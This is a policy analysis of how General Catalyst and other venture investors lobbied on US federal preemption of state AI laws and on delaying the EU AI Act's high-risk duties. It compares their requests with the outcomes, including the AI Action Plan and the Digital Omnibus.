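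An institute backed by a venture-capital firm will tend to ask for things that benefit all the firm's portfolio companies, such as larger budgets and faster purchasing. This may be why so much of its defence work is about procurement. When the companies' interests conflict, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute stays silent or backs the company in which the firm has more money at stake.

### More suppliers, or better-connected ones

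General Catalyst claims that the public benefits because governments will have more suppliers to choose from and will adopt useful technology sooner. The claim about choice is plausible. If a defence ministry has always bought from the same few contractors, meeting seven new companies gives it more options, and the competition might lower prices even if it buys from none of them. IESE's findings also suggest that young companies in Europe face real barriers. Faster adoption is a less clear benefit, because some of the requirements that slow purchasing serve a purpose. Cybersecurity certification, for example, is expensive for startups but is meant to keep military information from foreign spies.

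A useful test of each activity is whether it would benefit a startup without General Catalyst's money. Simpler certification would, and so would the safeguards for fair competition that the institute requested in July 2025. The trip on which it made that request didn't help Senra's rivals in making wire harnesses, because they weren't in the meetings. An official who has just met Senra may think she now knows the market, when she has met only companies that one investor selected. The selection may be good, since General Catalyst has put its own money behind it, but the firm chose these companies for their expected profits and has no reason to mention a better product from a company outside its portfolio.

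Governments can get many of the same benefits without the favouritism. An official who agrees to meet an investor's companies could also hold an open day for their competitors and publish both guest lists. The European Commission has proposed a more systematic option, an online marketplace that would connect national purchasing platforms. Companies could bid anywhere in the EU after submitting their documents once, and a startup would not need a well-connected investor to take part.

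## What have these firms and institutes asked of the US government?

An AI law can affect a venture investor's whole portfolio. In 2025, these investors mainly asked the US government to replace state AI rules with one national set. This requires preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. They disagreed about what the national rules should contain, and some wanted to block state rules before Congress had written any of its own.

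### What General Catalyst asked for

On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. The government published 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. The General Catalyst Institute responded with a letter in March. On its website, General Catalyst describes the letter as recommendations "of importance to founders and startups", but does not list the recommendations.

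Marc Bhargava, a managing director of the firm, was more specific when he testified before a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025. The previous week, the full committee had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Bhargava argued in his written testimony that a national framework was "preferable to a patchwork of state policies", and made four recommendations:

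- Investors should demand transparency, less bias and ethical standards from AI companies before their products have found a market.
- Companies should adopt model cards (short documents on a model's purpose and limits), audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as "an industry best practice".
- Industry, academia and civil society should create standards and test systems together.
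- The government should support pilot programmes, public research and sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and with some rules relaxed.

None of these would impose a legal duty on an AI company. But when Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked Bhargava whether disclosures such as model cards should be voluntary, he said the government should require them as long as the requirement was minimal, according to the hearing transcript (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). He suggested federal frameworks on how developers gather data, train models and test the results, and on what harm their technology might do.

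Bhargava said General Catalyst already examines these four things before it invests in an AI company. His proposal would therefore probably cost the firm's portfolio companies little, and might cost their competitors more. Still, he proposed holding everyone to what his firm says it demands of its own companies, which is better than asking for an exemption.

He gave Hippocratic AI, which he identified as a portfolio company, as an example of a good candidate for a sandbox. He wanted the government, the companies "and their investors" to watch such trials and use them to develop the rules for AI in health care. General Catalyst would then help write rules that apply to a company it partly owns. A sandbox could still produce useful evidence if the health agency decided what to measure and published the results.

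Bhargava also used Europe as a warning. He said some of the firm's European companies had sent auditors material on three models and waited more than a year without really hearing back. He complained that Article 10 of the EU AI Act required datasets to be "free of errors", and said he had probably never seen such a dataset in over a decade in technology. He overstated the requirement, which in the final Act applies only "to the best extent possible".

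It is less clear whether Bhargava supported the moratorium. He did not mention it in his opening statement, but Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, counted him as "supportive but with some caveats". Unlike a national framework, which replaces state rules with federal ones, a moratorium removes state rules before Congress has replaced them, and Congress may never do so. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called this "putting the cart before the horse". Bhargava warned that "a complete absence of guardrails could lead to real societal harm". Obernolte pointed out that states could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud, when someone used AI to break them.

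In September 2025, the White House science office, OSTP (2025), asked which regulatory reforms or other agency actions were "necessary to promote AI innovation and adoption", with a deadline of 27 October. The wording favoured suggestions for removing rules over suggestions for adding protections. The institute responded, but General Catalyst's list of filings gives only the subject of the response and none of its proposals.

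### What other investors asked for

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presents itself as the defender of "Little Tech", its name for startups. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) urged the government to "regulate harms, not AI model development" in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, their summary of the firm's March 2025 submission on the plan. The firm later set out a fuller programme in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

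True Ventures, a smaller venture firm, wrote its letter with help from founders. Coldebella, one of its partners, summarised the requests in *Our Letter on the AI Action Plan in the U.S*. The National Venture Capital Association addressed its *State AI Moratorium Letter* (2025) to the Senate majority leader, and lists its current priorities in *Artificial Intelligence*.

The table compares these documents with Bhargava's testimony and General Catalyst's July 2025 defence requests. A dash means that I found no request there.

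| Subject | General Catalyst | a16z | True Ventures | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | One federal framework | Federal rules for developing models, state rules for harmful uses | No "fragmented, multi-state regulation" | A ten-year moratorium on state and local rules, paired with federal standards |
| Liability | — | Existing law applies, and courts consider good-faith safeguards | Protection "if warranted" | — |
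| Open models | — | Continued federal support | — | — |
| Export controls | — | — | — | — |
| Computing power | Match China's infrastructure spending | A national institute offering computing power and data | Fewer barriers to clean energy | — |
| Procurement | Buy from new manufacturers | Keep purchasing accessible to startups | — | — |
| Safety testing | Minimal required frameworks, including for testing | Federal tests for national security risks | — | A national strategy that addresses the safety of the most advanced models |

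General Catalyst and a16z differ most on disclosure. The a16z roadmap would have developers state a model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms, and the period its training data covers. The answers could fit on one page and would not cover how the company trained or tested the model. Bhargava's frameworks would cover both. The roadmap would also exempt less powerful models, while Bhargava wanted companies "including startups" to describe the likely effects of their technology. His proposal is therefore stricter and would be harder on small companies.

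On liability, True Ventures suggested that the government might protect AI developers, which would leave some victims to bear their own losses. The a16z roadmap rejects the use of AI as a "liability shield" and would let states keep hearing injury claims. But it would have judges consider whether a company had followed best practice for its size.

Export controls are missing from all four columns, although they matter a great deal to Anthropic, one of General Catalyst's largest AI holdings. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for strict export controls and for transparency standards for AI development.

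In its March submission, a16z also asked the administration to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models. This would help startups, but the biggest developers would probably gain the most, since they train the biggest models and are the most attractive targets for lawsuits.

### Does regulation hurt startups most?

Nearly all these requests rest on an argument about startups, which goes roughly as follows:

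1. Complying with an AI law has fixed costs, which weigh most on startups.
2. States pass different laws, so a company that sells nationwide pays repeatedly.
3. A startup can't avoid the cost by leaving a state or raising its prices.
4. State AI laws therefore favour large companies, and Congress should override them.

The claim about fixed costs is plausible. Bhargava told the subcommittee that his digital-asset company had struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers to deal with each state. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the EU AI Act. But when a congressman asked about the effect of American state laws, Heather said he didn't know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's.

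The claim about repeated costs is weaker than it sounds. NVCA's letter cites more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, and laws often overlap. If ten states each required a $100,000 assessment, and a company could adapt its first assessment to each of the other nine states for $10,000, it would pay $190,000 rather than $1 million. Contradictory laws would cost much more, because the company might need a different product for each state.

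Colorado provides some of the best evidence for the investors' side. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law in 2024 despite worrying about its "complex compliance regime", and later supported a federal moratorium. His criticism is more persuasive than that of an investor with a financial interest, because he signed the law himself.

Startups probably have trouble avoiding state laws. According to a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, they can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost of compliance on to customers. A startup's online service can attract users in all 50 states before the company has hired a lawyer.

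The step from these premises to preemption is the weakest part of the argument, because a state can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with enormous computing power. A startup with 20 engineers would fall far below those thresholds. Other laws base their requirements on risk. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the subcommittee that Colorado's law required basic disclosures and impact assessments in "high-impact settings".

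Startup advocates reply that duties on large developers also affect the companies that build on their models. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, says in *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) that New York's RAISE Act would make developers less willing to offer their models by holding them liable for what users do. The effect depends on the duty. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $10 million on compliance and passes all of it on to customers, its prices rise by 0.1 percent, which adds $100 a year for a startup that spends $100,000 on its models. Liability is a more serious concern, because one large judgment could lead a developer to withdraw a model.

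Duties on large developers can also help startups. Kak argued that small companies are often blamed when an AI product causes harm, but lack the information about the underlying model they need to fix the problem. If the law made the developer disclose that information, these companies would be better off.

The investors also have stakes in large developers. Bhargava named Anthropic and Mistral as General Catalyst investments, and a16z told the White House in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) that its funds hold stakes in "numerous AI development firms". Preemption would relieve companies of every size, including the investors' largest holdings, which an exemption for small companies would not directly help.

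Even with exemptions, a small company that sells AI for hiring or health care may face strict duties because those uses are risky, and it would benefit from having only one set of rules to learn. That is a good reason for a federal standard in those fields, but a much weaker reason to free the largest developers from state law for ten years with nothing in its place.

### How the requests compare with the Action Plan

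Many policies in the July 2025 AI Action Plan resemble what investors had requested, though the plan left out some of their most important requests.

| Subject | Action Plan | Comparison with the requests |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules | Much weaker than preemption |
| Liability | No general protection for developers | True Ventures had suggested protection |
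| Open models | Encourage them | Matches a16z |
| Export controls | Strengthen controls on computing power and promote exports to allies | No matching request |
| Computing power | Improve the financial market for it and speed up permits for data centres | Close to True Ventures on energy, but without a16z's proposed institute |
| Procurement | Create a purchasing toolbox for agencies | Partly matches General Catalyst and a16z |
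| Safety testing | Evaluate advanced models for national security risks | Close to a16z's roadmap, but without Bhargava's required disclosures |
| Sandboxes | Set them up | Matches Bhargava |

The gap on state laws was unavoidable because a White House plan cannot override state law by itself. The think tank CNAS (2025) described the new plan's active promotion of American AI abroad as a marked change from the Biden administration's heavy reliance on export restrictions.

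General Catalyst told founders that the plan "validates our thesis" about AI, and NVCA welcomed it as "a strong step". Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own response. Just Security noted that OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable had also submitted their views. Because so many respondents asked for faster construction and fewer obstacles, a match between one letter and the plan is very weak evidence of who persuaded the White House.

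### The fight over state AI laws

The moratorium passed the House in May 2025. On 26 June NVCA told the Senate of its "strong support", and five days later the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. Congress did not enact that language.

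In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, and has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

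The White House also sent Congress a legislative framework in 2026 that combined preemption with proposals on children, creators and the workforce. It included regulatory sandboxes and public datasets for AI, both of which startups wanted, according to Engine's *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress*.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower compromise, a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). At the 2025 hearing, Trahan had called the ten-year moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", though she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. Obernolte had said he would like any moratorium to last "months, not years".

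The draft bill would pre-empt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This is close to a16z's position that Congress should regulate development and states should police harmful uses. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

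By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the midterm elections, except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The Democrats then won the midterms. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that their bills will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to remain but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

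In early December 2026, state AI laws remained in force unless a court had blocked them or a state had changed them, and investors still had no general federal law to replace them. A bargain is possible because Democrats want federal protections and investors want uniform rules. To reach one, Democrats would have to drop their resistance to limiting the states, and investors would have to drop theirs to federal duties that cost their companies money.

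### What investors ask for now

Investors now ask for more federal regulation than a moratorium alone would provide. NVCA supports a national strategy that addresses the safety of the most advanced models and encourages regulatory sandboxes. The a16z roadmap asks Congress to have a technical office test models for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological or nuclear attacks and evading human control. It would also bar children under 13 from using AI services without a parent's consent and require providers to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

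Andreessen Horowitz argues in the roadmap that its interests favour safe products, because its funds last 10 to 20 years and a boom followed by a bust would hurt them. This is partly right, since a fund that still owns a company in 2036 will suffer if customers stop trusting that company. But the fund can lose no more than it invested, while an AI-assisted attack could cause the public far larger losses. The fund's partners therefore have less reason than the public to pay for safety.

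The division between development and use would also be hard to apply. Some state laws are clearly on one side, such as a ban on AI-assisted fraud (use) or a requirement to test models before release (development). But a state might make developers pay when their models give teenagers instructions for self-harm. That law would penalize harm within the state, yet the obvious way to comply would be to train the model differently for users everywhere. If Congress adopts a16z's division, courts will have to decide whether such laws regulate development or use, and investors in large developers will have good reason to argue for development.

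## How did General Catalyst campaign to delay the EU AI Act?

General Catalyst asked for more time before the strictest duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act took effect. In March 2025 the firm's institute co-wrote a study that recommended postponing those duties by at least a year, and in July a coalition that the firm leads asked for two years. The EU eventually granted 12 to 16 months. General Catalyst may have had little influence on that decision, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and much larger lobbies also wanted a delay.

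### How a standard makes a duty checkable

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does for some uses in education and critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which the institute co-wrote, assumes that 10 to 20 percent of the EU's AI companies make such systems. The estimates it cites range from 5 percent, the low end of a Commission figure, to 33 percent, from a survey by the German AI Association and others.

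The Act states these duties in general terms. A high-risk system must keep records of what it does, for example, and must be accurate enough for its purpose. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that a company cannot tell from the Act what "transparency" or "risk management" means in law. Legislators left those details to harmonised standards, which come about in four steps:

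1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's requirements. It did so in May 2023.
2. A joint committee of more than 300 experts drafts the standards and votes on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which can take several months.
4. Companies that follow the published standard gain the presumption of compliance, so an authority that disagrees has to disprove it, as the European Commission explains.

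The duty of human oversight shows why companies want this. The Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, but some financial systems act faster than anyone can react. A standard would give the provider a checklist of the monitoring tools, controls and training it needs, and specify how to test that they work.

If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". A company can also pay lawyers and engineers to argue that its product complies with the law without following the standards, but Kilian and colleagues consider this too expensive for most startups. They also worry that authorities will treat such companies with suspicion, even though the law doesn't require this.

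### Why the standards were late

The Commission originally gave the committee until the end of April 2025, or about 23 months, to write the standards. The median European standard takes 28.5 months, according to Kilian and colleagues, and these were unusually difficult. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes the difficulty to AI systems being partly random and dependent on data, and to immature methods for evaluating them. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that consensus is slow because the committee is one of Europe's largest and most diverse. He also says the Commission asked it to standardise some things for which no established practice existed.

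In March 2025, Kilian and colleagues expected the Commission to extend the deadline to August and publish the finished standards around the start of 2026. The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had six to eight months to apply the standards.

The study's own list of drafts suggests that the problem was even worse, because a company that wanted to rely on two of the standards would have had no time to prepare. The committee forecast a vote on its quality management standard for 29 July 2026, four days before the duties were due to begin, and a vote on a logging standard for late September, almost two months after that start date. The Commission's review would have taken further time.

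### What the institute's study found

Linda Jäck was the institute's author. Robert Kilian is chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Dominik Ebel, a doctoral candidate at Heidelberg University, also works at CertifAI. A testing company has mixed interests here, since strict rules bring it customers and a delay postpones that business. Kilian's association, however, represents companies that would have to pay for the tests.

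The three interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 staff, in fields from agriculture to insurance. Most called the August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that one standard typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help. The committee was planning about 35 standards.

Some interviewees expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Kilian and colleagues concede that these sums might be reasonable for a company that sells high-risk AI. They worry more about companies outside the high-risk category that will follow the standards anyway to reassure their customers.

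Some of the problems were specific to an industry. A legal technology startup could not see how to reconcile lawyers' duty of secrecy with the requirement to keep logs. Transport companies found that nearly all their dynamic systems, including ordinary route planning, might count as high-risk. But some established companies, particularly makers of medical devices, were fairly confident of meeting the deadline because they already worked under similar rules.

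The study recommended a delay of at least 12 months and a drastic cut in the number of standards. It also wanted free access to drafts, guidance for each industry, and public money to help small companies take part in the committees, where large American technology and consulting companies often hold the majority. The authors worried that these companies' influence would crowd out European values. (Jäck's own employer is the institute of an American investment firm.)

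The interviews support some of these recommendations much better than others. A delay helps if companies have six months to comply and need 12. But a company that will spend €200,000 a year on compliance will still spend it after a delay, so the cost figures are an argument for subsidies or fewer standards. According to the paper, implementing about 35 standards would probably take a startup years. If so, one extra year would not be nearly enough, and cutting the number of standards should have been a higher priority than moving the date.

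*Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gives different figures. It puts the time needed for one standard at 6 to 12 months, and its annual costs for small and medium-sized companies start at about €200,000, while the study's range starts at €100,000. The difference in time matters more, because a company that needs only six months for a standard could have met the original deadline.

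### Who was in the sample

The study's description of its 23 interviewees does not explain how the authors chose them. It names five: Mistral, Helsing, Merantix, Langdock and Xayn. Four are German, so the authors may well have recruited through their own contacts. The description covers businesses and public bodies but mentions no civil society groups. That matters because nearly everyone a regulation burdens would like it to start later, while a group representing patients or job applicants might have explained how a delay would harm them.

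General Catalyst has invested in at least two of the five, Mistral and Helsing. It led Mistral's €468 million funding round in June 2024 and Helsing's €450 million round a month later, according to BeBeez (2025). The study's first page lists Jäck's post at the institute, but neither that note nor the passages that name the two companies mention that the institute's parent owns part of them. The OECD summary credits the institute and presents Helsing and Mistral as examples of leading European AI providers, also without mentioning the stakes.

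Disclosure would have taken one sentence. It probably would not have changed the findings, since the two companies are only 9 percent of the sample. They are also odd choices for assessing the high-risk rules, because the Act excludes military AI, which is Helsing's business, and does not treat general-purpose models like Mistral's as high-risk in themselves. According to the study, defence companies were included to look for indirect effects. Still, a reader can learn little from the study's two best-known companies about the burden on a small company that sells, say, exam-marking software.

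Kilian's next study was better designed. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) explain that they deliberately chose participants from different backgrounds, including civil society organisations. They held 15 interviews and a workshop, and two researchers coded the answers. Companies and civil society groups both supported the Act's aims and wanted clearer guidance, but civil society groups warned against reopening the Act, a view the March study had no obvious way of picking up. The new study also proposed adjusting the deadlines, so the case for some delay did not depend on the first sample.

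### A coalition of customers

General Catalyst had assembled a coalition by the time the March study came out. In February 2025, it launched the EU AI Champions Initiative with more than 60 European companies at an AI summit in Paris hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025) announced an immediate follow-up dialogue with the president of the European Commission and several heads of state and government, an audience few startups or venture firms could get.

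The launch announcement asked for simpler regulation and harmonised technology laws, but not for a delay to the AI Act. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the firm's head of Europe, signed the foreword to General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), published with the launch. In an interview early that year, she took a similar line to the announcement. She said that no specific act was necessarily the problem and complained instead about "the lack of clarity and the lack of guidance", BeBeez reported.

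The coalition also had a commercial use. Its stated aim was to speed up AI adoption in established industries by bringing large companies together with technology providers. General Catalyst's examples included SAP's work with Mistral and a defence intelligence system from Loft Orbital and Helsing. The firm's AI companies need large manufacturers and banks as customers. Campaigning for lighter rules gave both groups a shared project, and success would give the large companies less reason to hesitate before buying.

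The EU AI Champions Initiative later grew, by its own count, to more than 110 organisations with 3.7 million jobs. Officials would find a group of that size harder to ignore than a letter from an American venture firm alone, which would probably have made little impression.

### The "Stop the Clock" letter

On 3 July 2025 the coalition published an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and three of her colleagues. The coalition asked for a two-year "clock-stop", which would postpone the dates on which duties under the Act begin to apply. Of the 58 signatories, five head industry associations and most of the others lead companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies.

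General Catalyst is not among the letter's signatories. Zu Fürstenberg signed for "EU AI Champions", and the letter was written on behalf of "leaders of European companies". The coalition's website discloses above the letter that General Catalyst leads the initiative, but a Commission official who received only the letter would not have learned from it that an American investor had organised the coalition.

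Some people involved in the March study also signed the letter. Kilian signed for the German AI Association, and the chief executive of Mistral and a leader of Langdock signed for their companies, both of which had been interviewed for the study. Helsing did not sign. Because of this overlap, the letter and the study are not independent evidence that companies needed more time.

The letter asked for a two-year delay, where the study had proposed one year, and did not explain why one would not be enough. It also asked to postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models, which were due to begin a month later, on 2 August 2025. The study gave no support for this second request, because its argument was about late harmonised standards and it noted that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

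The letter's reason for a delay was that the Commission had not yet released its code of practice for these models. The complaint was fair, because developers had a month left and did not know what the code would say. A delay would also have been valuable to Mistral, which develops such models.

The Commission refused to delay the Act. It published the code on 10 July, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule three weeks later.

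### From refusal to law

The Commission changed its position on high-risk systems within five months. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, alongside a separate omnibus on data protection and other digital laws. Under the amendment, the start of the high-risk duties would depend on when standards and other support were ready. EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes* gives the latest possible start dates as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

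Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, was one of its two lead negotiators on the AI amendment. He met General Catalyst on 23 April 2026, according to MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara* (2026), a third-party copy of the Parliament's meeting records. The entry's procedure number is for the data omnibus, on which McNamara had a lesser role, although its subject, "Digital Omnibus", makes the meeting look like one about the AI delay. The firm may also have raised the AI Act, since negotiators were about to agree on the amendment, but the entry is not evidence that it did.

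McNamara logged 19 meetings under the AI amendment's number, including meetings with OpenAI, IBM, Adobe, Mastercard, banks, doctors and a civil liberties group. None was with General Catalyst. He had also met Mistral to discuss the EU's "strategic AI priorities" on 8 July 2025, five days after the letter and four months before the amendment existed.

The Commission had proposed tying the start dates to the readiness of standards, but the compromise that negotiators reached in May 2026 set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the text in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on listed uses would have begun.

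The table compares the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with the requests in the study and the letter. A dash means no specific request.

| Subject | Study, March 2025 | Letter, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | At least 12 months' delay | 24 months | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | At least 12 months' delay | 24 months (implied) | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
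| General-purpose models | — | 24 months | No delay |
| Transparency duties | — | — | Began on 2 August 2026, with four extra months for existing systems to mark AI-generated content |
| Number of standards | Far fewer than 35 | — | Asks for further standards that combine AI and product rules |
| Guidance | Practical guidance for each industry | — | Guidelines on combining AI and product rules by August 2027 |
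| Other simplification | — | Simpler rules for companies of all sizes | Simpler quality management for small firms and lighter registration |

The EU therefore adopted the delay requested in the study. It adopted between half and two-thirds of the delay the letter requested for high-risk systems, and none of the delay for general-purpose models. The study's request for fewer standards may have backfired, since the new law calls for the standards bodies to write more. The additional standards might still save work for medical device makers, who could follow one combined standard instead of two.

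The amendment also added duties that neither document had requested. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems designed to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such material. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to inspect and fine the companies it supervises.

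### More than a delay

The new dates also affect which systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. Under an older rule in the Act, these duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The amendment clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date can keep selling the same model without extra obligations. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

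Suppose a company starts selling exam-marking software to private schools in November 2027. Under the original dates, the software would have had to meet the high-risk requirements before its launch, but under the new dates it never has to, as long as its design stays essentially the same. Most software companies will want to change their products before long, so this exemption will often be short. But it rewards companies that launch just before the deadline and then leave the product unchanged, even if it has a serious flaw.

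General Catalyst probably saved little directly from the delay. A startup that expected to spend €200,000 a year on compliance, and spent nothing during the extra 16 months, would save about €267,000. A fund with a 10 percent stake would gain about €27,000, so even fifty such startups would bring General Catalyst's funds only about €1.3 million. The firm had more to gain if the delay persuaded large companies to buy AI products sooner, though nobody seems to have measured that effect.

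### Would the delay have happened anyway?

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Union gives this reason in the amendment itself, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. McNamara, who had no stake in the companies, agreed. *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026), written just after the adoption, traced the proposal to "a stark, practical crisis" over the standards. A June 2025 update to the guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) also reported that drafting was behind schedule. A researcher at the Future of Life Institute worked on the guide, and the institute generally wants stricter AI regulation, so it had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

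The EU also had a precedent for a delay, having postponed its new medical device rules by a year in 2020 because of the pandemic. Officials facing an unworkable deadline would have thought of a postponement without General Catalyst's help.

However, the EU could have responded to the late standards in other ways. The Commission could have written common specifications after the standards bodies missed their deadline. It could have delayed the duties only for small companies, which had the strongest case for a delay, or kept its own plan to start the duties once the standards were ready. Lobbying could have affected the choice between these options even if it had nothing to do with the standards being late.

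Other organisations besides General Catalyst also pressed for a delay. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the large German industry association Bitkom, asked for a 24-month delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The July letter welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing the Act, so the idea was already circulating by then. The March study had already made a detailed case for it.

American technology companies had far more access than General Catalyst. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* counted around 2,500 meetings between American organisations and members of the European Parliament after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, including 699 with large technology and IT companies. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* describes a report that found these companies' demands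 closely matched the two omnibus proposals.

The US government's role is harder to establish. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory argues in Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure* that the technology companies exploited the Trump administration's hostility to European digital rules. The Nenagh Guardian's *Prestigious role for MEP*, a local newspaper's report on McNamara's appointment, says the administration was paying considerable attention to the AI Act. The administration's hostility and attention could both have made the Commission more willing to compromise, but neither report quotes an American request to postpone the high-risk duties.

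The results also suggest that General Catalyst's influence was modest. The coalition got the delay it wanted for high-risk systems, where many others wanted the same thing and the standards were late. It failed to get one for general-purpose models, where its case was weaker and Mistral had a lot to gain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the letter arrived only 30 days before the duties on general-purpose models began. The EU took eight months to pass the high-risk delay, so even a sympathetic Commission could hardly have changed the law in time.

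General Catalyst's most plausible contribution was making a delay easier to defend. An official who proposed one could cite interviews with European startups and a letter from the heads of Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, which sounded much better than citing Google or Meta. It is unknown whether any official needed this help.

### A retreat, or a short reprieve?

Critics saw the omnibus package as a retreat from protecting the public. The report described in The Brussels Times says the changes seriously damaged citizens' digital rights, although that criticism covers data protection as well as the AI Act. At a parliamentary hearing before the adoption, the lead negotiators discussed concerns about who would benefit from the amendments, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

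The critics are right that the delay harms some people. If a biased system wrongly denies people an essential service in early 2027, they will lack protections that the original Act would have given them. How many people this affects depends on how well companies would have complied without standards. If most would have rushed the paperwork and left their products unchanged, the public lost little.

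Industry got much less than it requested. The delay was eight months shorter than Bitkom wanted for listed uses and a year shorter for products. Most of the duties survived, and law firms told clients throughout the summer to keep preparing. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reminded companies that the transparency duties would begin within days, and A&O Shearman's briefing listed compliance priorities.

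The fixed dates could also cause trouble for the companies that wanted a delay. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties might have begun before December 2027 if the standards had been ready. The final law guarantees companies the full 16-month delay, but the start date no longer depends on whether the standards exist. The deadline for listed uses is in early December 2027, so any standard published in the Official Journal after early December 2026 will again leave companies less than the 12 months that Kilian's interviewees said they needed.

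## How do they work with international bodies and with other governments?

The General Catalyst Institute's study of EU standards also reached readers through the OECD, which has much more influence with governments than a venture firm does. In India, General Catalyst promised $5 billion of investment at an event the prime minister attended, and in Washington its institute helped pay for a think tank's report on AI in the Gulf. These efforts brought the firm attention, but there is little evidence that any government changed a policy because of them.

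### Publishing on the OECD's website

The OECD's AI policy website has a blog, which the OECD's *The AI Wonk* describes as a space for its network of AI experts "and guest contributors". Guests don't need to work at the OECD or sit on its committees. The summary of the standards study probably appeared on this blog, because the OECD's page *Linda Jäck* lists the institute's author on the study as a contributor and gives her job as policy officer at General Catalyst.

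The OECD does not seem to publish its rules for guest posts on AI, but its blog on innovation in government offers a rough comparison. According to OPSI's *Contributing a Guest Blog*, outsiders email a draft, normally of 500 to 800 words, and staff decide whether to publish it. If the AI blog works similarly, an editor read the summary, but probably nobody checked the interviews behind it or asked who owned the companies it named.

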